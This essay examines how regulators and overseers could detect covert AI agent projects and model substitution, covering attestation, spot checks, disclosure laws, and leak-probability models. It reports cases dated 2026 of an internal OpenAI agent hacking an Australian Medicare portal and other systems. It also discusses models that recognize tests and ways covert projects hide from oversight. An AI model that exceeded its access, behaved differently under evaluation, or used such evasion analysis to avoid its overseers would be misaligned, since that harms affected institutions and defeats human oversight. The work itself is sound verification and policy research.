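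Several research proposals address the possibility that a developer gives users a different model from the one audited. *Attestable Audits* (2025) relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it is running. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the tests, and neither can see what the other loaded. The environment runs the tests and publishes the results with hashes of the model and its code. Users later receive proof that their answers come from the audited model. Under a rule against agents, the hashes would also need to cover the harness and the approval settings, because a developer can turn a coding assistant into an agent without changing the model.

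*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes spot checks on whether a provider is running the agreed model. A language model processes each request through a series of layers, and the provider would record the values passing between blocks of layers, with a hash of each. The customer would then pick a block and have a trusted execution environment repeat its calculation with the agreed model. Almost any block will fail to match if the provider has swapped the whole model, but if it has altered only a few blocks, the customer will need many random checks to find one, as a verifier does when re-running samples of declared training. The checks cover only the requests that the provider records, so they would miss an agent running on another server.

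An outside tester without access to the provider's computers has to judge a model by its answers, as the West Virginia team judged cars by their exhaust. Testing AI models this way is harder than testing cars. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that models from the same family can differ only subtly, and that a provider can hide the differences by changing the instructions or editing the answers. A coding model with some extra agent training would be closely related to the declared model, so its answers might differ only subtly.

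Honest companies also change their systems after a test. They might rewrite the model's standing instructions or use a less precise number format to save money. *CertClaim* (2026), which concerns coding-agent services, finds that existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers after such changes or miss models derived from the declared one. It proposes that the provider's claim list every version of the service the provider is authorized to run. The auditor then checks whether any single one of those versions could explain all the evidence. A regulator could keep versions that act without a person's approval off the list.

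None of this would expose a model that has learned to recognize tests. For cars, Carder and colleagues suggested surprise driving schedules and regular changes to the official one. An AI evaluator could similarly write new tasks for each test and mix them with requests from real users. The evaluator would also have to copy the ordinary setting closely, including the tools, account names and length of the work, since a difference in any of these might reveal the test, as a motionless steering wheel did to Volkswagen's software.

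### Nobody can rent a covert agent

The West Virginia team could test a Jetta without asking Volkswagen because the company sold Jettas to the public. An AI developer might never offer its agent outside the company. If it used the agent only to write its own software, no customer or researcher would see the results, and unless developers had to disclose the models they use internally, a regulator might not know there was anything to test. Outsiders are more likely to discover an agent that shops, negotiates or answers customers, because the people and websites it deals with could notice that no person is involved.

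An inspector's closest equivalent to renting a Jetta would be to choose running copies of a model from the developer's servers, instead of accepting a copy the developer had prepared. Suppose 20 of 1,000 running copies are forbidden agents. A random sample of 50 would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and three such inspections together would have about a 95 percent chance. But a developer could stop the 20 copies in seconds when an inspector arrived, so the inspector would need a continuous record of which models had been running, made by equipment the developer could not alter.

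Even with that record, the verifier has no numerical limit like the 0.043 grams per kilometer that applied to the Jetta. The car's emissions were so far above that limit that small measurement errors did not matter. A rule against agents would need a similarly clear measure, such as the number of actions a system takes before a person approves one. An inspector could then check whether that number differed between the evaluation and the company's daily work. The inspector would have no daily record for a covert agent on an undeclared server, so someone would first have to find the server.

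## What boards, safety staff and regulators of AI companies learned late

Some of the developer's own staff would be the first to know about a covert agent on an undeclared server. Whether its board, safety team and regulators found out would depend on how information travels inside the company. Nobody has publicly established that a leading AI company has run a covert agent project. The cases below involve lawful products, research and accidents, and the people involved often dispute whether anyone meant to hide anything. They still show how long overseers with formal authority can go without knowing what a company's models are doing.

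### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Altman returned five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

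Helen Toner, one of the three, gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for months. Their reply may explain why nobody asked for the board's approval, but it doesn't contradict her claim that the board did not know.

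A test in India is closer to hidden work. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tried out an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for that review. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version without prior review. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which no executive had mentioned the test.

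Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the joint review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The firm concluded that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, that the board had acted within its discretion, and that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, responded that they had told the investigators deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

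Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. His testimony supports the claim that senior staff distrusted Altman, but it is weaker evidence for the individual incidents in the memo. The India test is the best-supported example, because Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had skipped the review.

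### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved non-public data from it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released at a senator's request, to reconstruct what happened next.

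| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about its agent's breach for up to 54 days. It found the breach in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but did not tell the agency for at least 29 more days. It then emailed an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, so the government caused part of the delay.

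OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and it offered to brief the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that, at that stage, nobody was believed to have lost personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He complained about the delay, and Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) describes officials as furious that disclosure had taken months. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Albanese told Altman he was disappointed. It also reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

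Two other incidents that year each involved one of these two kinds of delay. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat was over and the FBI had learned of it. In the other incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Better monitoring would address the Hugging Face delay, but avoiding the wiki delay would have required someone to pass on what staff already knew.

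### Anthropic's August risk report

The dispute at Anthropic is about how the company described its own evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, estimated the dangers from the company's models as of mid-July. The report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

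METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but called a true speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

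The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close to two that estimate was. They know now because Anthropic gave METR both versions and let it publish the disagreement, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic was trying to hide the speedup.

METR also measured the speedup itself between August and October, using internal benchmark scores, training data and interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up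 other developers.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its amended securities filing of November 10 said it had met the threshold, a judgment based on expectations about future models rather than observations of current ones.

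### How internal work goes unseen

A company may keep its strongest model for internal use. Anthropic's August report disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that the company had no plans to sell. It is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). People who see only a company's released models may misjudge how fast it is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by ordinary progress, but that including its internal models makes a lasting acceleration much clearer.

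Safeguards can also leave out a company's own staff and contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. If a company treats staff and contractors as trusted users, its safety team may collect less information about them than about its customers.

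Need-to-know rules can keep safety staff from learning that a project exists. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun "tenting" its projects. Staff working on the model o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the Strawberry tent before discussing it in shared offices. AI companies have good reason to adopt such rules, because rivals and foreign governments try to steal their work. But the same rules would let a team refuse to answer a safety researcher without seeming to hide anything, and even a researcher with the right to see every project could not ask about one they had never heard of.

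A separate legal entity can put work beyond an overseer's reach. OpenAI's directors had authority over OpenAI, but Microsoft ran the India test. Toner also said that the board did not know for a long time that Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. He gave up control in 2024. Nobody has suggested that the fund developed AI in secret. An affiliate that did develop AI in secret could have its own accounts, staff and contracts for computing power, and the parent company's directors would see little beyond the amount budgeted for it.

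A safety review that begins only when a company prepares a release will miss models the company never plans to release. The joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed deployments, so the argument over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether that model needed a review. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment. That review comes before any internal use, but still after training, and the company has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

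### What disclosure laws would have caught

The table gives a rough judgment of how five remedies would have worked in three of these cases.

| Remedy | India test | Medicare breach | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, in a confidential filing |
| EU code of practice | Probably not | Unclear | Perhaps |
| Evaluators inside the company | Only if they could also question Microsoft | Yes, up to a month sooner | Yes |
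| Board access to computing records | Probably not | The run, but not the hacking | No |
| Statements signed by employees | Perhaps | Not before the company's own review | No |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This is an advance in the oversight of internal models because the duty applies even before a model is released.

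The law's duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that markedly raises catastrophic risk. As far as anyone has reported, the Medicare agent did none of these things. Even if the law had applied, the 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the notice would have been due by August 27. That was two weeks before the email to Services Australia, but the notice would have gone to California, and it would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

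SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic's wording would probably fall within the exception. The state might have learned from a confidential summary how close the estimate was to two, but only if Anthropic had included the estimate.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but only those who work on critical safety risks. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter, which would have been more dependable than meeting a director in a hallway. OpenAI's exit agreements show why employees need protection. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and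 was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess serious risks throughout a model's development and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be well before its release. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and its preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company could dispute whether an agent that writes its product's code is essential. Services Australia is also outside the EU, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to tell anyone in Europe.

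SB 53 and the EU rules would both miss a small agent project built on a small model. Alibaba's coding model, for example, would have to be trained on more than 5,000 trillion tokens to come under SB 53, and on more than 500 trillion to reach the EU threshold.

### Evaluators, computing records and signatures

Evaluators inside a company can find what its published reports leave out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low but said the report's evidence did not establish this.

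How much evaluators find depends on the terms of their access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. METR had far more data for the later study of the speedup and could state when a redaction mattered, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. A regulator entitled to the unredacted text could check the evaluators' reasoning without giving rivals the details. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for that purpose.

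Evaluators also need access at the right time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the month ending March 16. The Medicare breach happened three months later. Evaluators at OpenAI that summer could not have read billions of runs, and might have been no better than the company at finding the one behind the breach. But with access to the security team's records, they could have told the Australian government about the breach in mid-August.

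Directors could learn about unreleased models without relying on the chief executive if they had direct access to computing records. Their staff would need a list of jobs, each with an owner and a purpose, and the right to question the owner. Monthly totals would not be enough, because a 64-chip run would be only about 0.01 percent of the total at a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even the list would miss some research if it left out the smallest jobs. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The list would also omit work done on a partner's computers, as the India test presumably was.

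Signed statements would not have revealed the Medicare breach in July, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have known of it then. By mid-August the security team could not honestly have signed one. The German wiki is a better test of signed statements, because some staff knew about it for weeks. If 1 employee in 100 knew, five randomly chosen signers would have had about a 5 percent chance of including at least one who knew (1 − 0.99⁵), and 100 signers about a 63 percent chance.

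Choosing signers who monitor agents or combine models would work better than choosing them at random. Scher suggests a rule like the American law that makes chief executives certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. A list of every model the signer's team had trained or used that quarter would be better than a broad promise that no forbidden work is under way, because it would leave less room to argue about what counts as forbidden. An evaluator could also compare the list with the computing records.

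## Which traces were hardest to suppress

An evaluator who compares signed lists with computing records uses one source to find gaps in the other. The covert projects in Iraq, in the Soviet Union and at Volkswagen were exposed in much the same way, because someone outside the managers' control had evidence that the managers could not alter. The table shows how long each project stayed hidden before it was first exposed, and lists separately what later settled the matter. Nobody has shown that anyone meant to hide the last two projects in the table.

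| Case | Tactic | Time hidden | What first exposed it | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Compartments | 3 years from the public, hardly at all from Moscow | Soviet spies | The bombing of Hiroshima |
| Soviet biological weapons | Civilian institutes as cover | 16 years | A defector | Russia's declaration in 1992 |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Split procurement, moving equipment | About 10 years | Satellite images | Inspectors' photographs |
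| Iraq's biological weapons | A false animal-feed factory | About 10 years | A supplier's sales records | Iraq's admissions after a defection |
| India's 1998 tests | Night work and a decoy | 7 weeks | Seismic stations | India's announcement |
| Iran's Natanz plant | A secret site alongside declared work | Until 2002 | An opposition group | IAEA inspectors |
| Volkswagen | Software that recognized tests | 5 years | A university's road tests | An employee, then the company |
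| Servers bought by Company-1 | Front company, dummy servers | About 2 years | Not public | One guilty plea; trials pending |
| Shenzhen lithography machine | Compartments, false names | Unclear | Insiders who spoke to Reuters | A Huawei executive, in part |
| GPT-4 test in India | Work at a partner company | Unclear | An employee | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's Medicare breach | None shown | Up to 54 days from OpenAI, 83 from Australia | OpenAI's review of its own logs | The Australian agency |

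People with inside knowledge were the first to expose four of the eleven cases, and perhaps also Natanz, where the opposition group's sources are uncertain. Instruments outside the project's control first exposed three others: satellites over Iraq, seismometers after India's tests, and the portable analyzer in a rented Volkswagen. These counts are only suggestive because the cases are so few and so different.

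The first exposure rarely settled whether there had been a violation. Confirmation usually came from the hider, or from someone on the hider's side, once it had become harder to deny the violation than to admit it. A trace can therefore be useful without proving a violation, as long as the developer cannot explain it away. Iraq, for example, never found a believable explanation for 17 tonnes of growth medium.

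### Ranking the traces of an agent project

A trace is hard to suppress if the project needs whatever leaves it, hiding it is expensive, and an outsider holds a copy of the record. The next table ranks six traces on those grounds, starting with the hardest to suppress. The order is a judgment and assumes a project big enough to train a leading model from scratch.

| Trace | Can the project do without it? | What does hiding it cost? | Does an outsider hold a copy? |
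|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | No | Front companies, a markup, or buying years ahead | Yes: chip makers, shippers, resellers |
| People | Not yet | Slower work, guards, high pay | Yes, in their memories |
| Site and power | No, though it can share a lawful site | A lot for a big cluster, little for a small one | Utilities and satellite operators |
| Money | No | Little for a state, more for a company with auditors | Banks and suppliers |
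| Unexplained capability | Yes, if the agent stays in-house | Most of the agent's uses | Only those who deal with the agent |
| Publications | Yes | Almost nothing | Yes, of earlier papers |

Chip supply was the hardest trace to suppress because so few companies handle the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has no rival of similar scale in the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. They argue that tracking new chips, unlike searching for hidden sites, would keep working no matter how small the clusters a rule forbids, because each chip has its own record. But the records are much weaker for chips that changed hands before tracking began.

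The people involved were the second hardest trace to suppress. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own reports and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out suppliers' staff and the people who built the data centers. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and one of its researchers guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the best 500 stopped work. A verifier could keep track of 500 people by name. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project or as customers looking for unregistered chips. The people running a real covert project would then have to wonder whether they could trust anyone they approached.

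Financial records rank lower because people can forge them. Baker and colleagues regard audits as a supplement to other checks, though they note that forgery is harder when an accountant might report it.

A developer can suppress the trace of unexplained capability by keeping the agent in-house, but that gives up most of the reason for building one. If the developer uses the agent openly, observers may struggle to tell whether an economic or military advance came from forbidden AI, permitted AI or neither. Baker and colleagues also warn that the signs might appear only after the harm. Publications are the easiest trace to suppress because researchers only have to stay silent, though Scher expects that some who think the rule is wrong would publish their results or hold events.

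The order changes for a project that trains a published model on 64 chips. The people who know about it would be the best remaining trace, but there might be only five or ten of them.

### How likely someone is to talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. In his model, everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance each year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough. When that chance is small, the model simplifies to

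chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−Npt),

where N is the number of people who know, p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year, and t is the number of years.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed American secrets: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each became public. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 agency staff over six years, which gives a p of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million. He used this figure, the lowest of the three, so that his assumptions would favor the conspirators. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a p 60 times higher.

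For 500 people over 5 years, Npt is 500 × 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ × 5 ≈ 0.01, which gives about a 1 percent chance of exposure. For 5,000 people over 10 years, Npt is about 0.2, which gives about an 18 percent chance.

| Project | Chance of exposure, low p | Chance of exposure, high p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people for 1 year | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| 500 people for 5 years | 1% | 46% |
| 5,000 people for 10 years | 18% | Almost 100% |

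The middle row runs from 1 to 46 percent, so the model gives little information about any single project unless someone can narrow down p. It is just as hard to decide whom to count. If all 30,000 employees of Biopreparat had known its purpose, the low estimate would give even odds of exposure in under six years and an 86 percent chance by the sixteenth year, when the first major defector left. But at Vector, only 30 of 4,200 employees had the clearance to know. If the same share applied across the agency, about 214 people would have known, and the chance of exposure over 16 years would fall to 1.4 percent.

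*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes the same complaint about Grimes's use of staff totals and adds several others, including that a leak often exposes nothing. A technician at the telephone company AT&T described the National Security Agency's access to its network in 2006, and two of the agency's employees also raised the alarm, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals throughout the study, which few covert projects would do. Grimes also counted that study as 25 years long, starting when penicillin could have cured the men, although officials had been deceiving them for 40.

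The objections are more serious for state programs. Intelligence agencies employ people who keep secrets for a living, divide the work so that few people know the whole program, and can discredit or punish anyone who talks. All three of Grimes's cases come from the United States, where a whistleblower can go to a newspaper. A Soviet scientist who talked risked much more, so p was presumably lower there. The model also treats each person's decision as independent, whereas a political crisis might lead many people to talk at once.

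Counting the whole staff makes p too low, and using only secrets that came out makes it too high. Grimes acknowledged the second problem but thought his generous head counts outweighed it. Nobody can check that without knowing about the secrets that never came out.

The model is better for comparing two projects in the same country, or for judging a policy. If rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers made each person ten times as likely to report, the chance of exposing the 500-person project would rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent at the low estimate. The chance of exposing a team of ten working for a year would still be 0.04 percent.

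### Research that needs only eight chips

Scher argues that covert AI research could be harder to detect than a weapons program because many experiments need very few chips and because AI systems are taking over work from researchers who might otherwise reveal it.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, then used the original papers to estimate how much computing each had taken to develop. About half needed less hardware than eight H100 chips. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat all those experiments in 28 hours. According to MIRI, about two-thirds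 of the innovations needed less hardware than 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit for registering a cluster.

These figures leave out much of the computation that the research required. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in successful papers, not the failures before them or the larger tests that often came later. The list also excludes innovations that companies kept to themselves, as well as reinforcement learning, which matters most for agents. Among innovations that needed more than minimal computation, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount of hardware roughly doubled. If those trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s.

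One reply to Scher's worry, which his paper acknowledges, is that developers still have to show that an idea works at scale. Engineers at leading companies report that many ideas work in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most valuable improvements also look less impressive on small models. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of 2017's notable models, they estimate that it needed about 77 times as much.

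They then reconstructed the overall gain in efficiency up to 2023, which came to a factor of 3,360. The move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7. Because the gains multiply, their share of the total is a ratio of logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88.

Two changes that help mainly at large scale account for 88 percent of the progress. The larger figures are extrapolations, since Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million parameters. An eightfold advantage is also easy to notice, so a small covert laboratory could still have spotted the Transformer. It would have had difficulty telling which of several promising ideas would keep working at large scale.

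To find out, it would need many chips of its own or time on a monitored cluster. MIRI proposes that anyone training with more than 10²² FLOP hand over the code so inspectors can check it against a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

This reply is fairly strong if a project's goal is to overtake the leading laboratories, but much weaker if the goal is just a working agent. In that case, the developers can follow published methods, so they have no new algorithm to test, and a run like Surge AI's would be too small to trigger MIRI's check.

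### When AI systems replace the researchers

Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, a covert project will no longer need human experts, only computing power. The leak model can give a rough idea of how that would change the chance of exposure.

The 2016 version mishandled a shrinking staff. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time in this version, which is impossible. The error did not affect the formula for a constant staff. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used a corrected version that adds up the risk over time, but kept the same estimate of p. For small risks, the correction amounts to replacing Nt with the total number of person-years.

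Suppose a project starts with 500 people and automation halves the staff every year. Over five years it uses about 700 person-years instead of 2,500. The chance of exposure drops from 46 to 16 percent at the high estimate of p, and from 1 to 0.3 percent at the low one.

The people who remained, such as technicians who replace faulty chips, might also know less about the project. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report forbidden work. A covert project would need someone to remove that training, and that person could become another witness.

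A verifier can also monitor AI systems that do research more closely than human researchers. Few people would object to software that reads everything an AI system writes, but monitoring a scientist that way raises legal and moral problems. This monitoring works only on chips that the verifier already knows about. For undeclared sites, Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective methods, and automating research would directly weaken whistleblowing. MIRI cites the prospect of automated research as a main reason to reach an agreement soon.

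### The projects that nobody caught

The cases in the first table are a biased sample because they include only projects that became known. As Hagen observes, nobody can give an example of a secret that is still intact. The cases therefore show which traces exposed these projects, but not how often the same traces went unnoticed elsewhere.

South Africa shows what such a case might look like. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. Other governments had suspected a weapons program since at least 1977, when Soviet and then American satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure. But nobody outside the country had proved that it had finished any weapons. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, IAEA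 inspectors examined its uranium for more than a year before the government told them about the bombs. They then got access to the weapons sites and enrichment records, and found the government's account consistent.

Satellites had found South Africa's test site, which was large and in the open, but its six bombs fit in a vault. The country also mined its own uranium and enriched it in its own plant, so no foreign supplier had a record of how much it had. A country that made its own AI chips would have a similar advantage, and China is already building up a domestic supply chain. Under the leak model, South Africa's silence is not especially surprising. If 300 people had known for 14 years, the chance of exposure would have been 2 percent at the low estimate of p and 64 percent at the high one.

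De Klerk had reasons to disclose a program his government had already ended. The owner of a working AI agent would have no such reason, so a similar AI program might never become public.

Verifiers can estimate how much they are missing if they have two independent ways of looking. Suppose employees' tips expose ten covert projects, chip records expose eight, and four are on both lists. The tips found half of the projects that the chip records found. If they also found half of all projects, the total is

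10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20.

The verifier knows of 14, so about six remain hidden. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way, by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. But if one method misses a covert project, the other often will too, so the true number is probably higher. A few engineers training an agent on chips their university has owned for years would probably not appear on either list.
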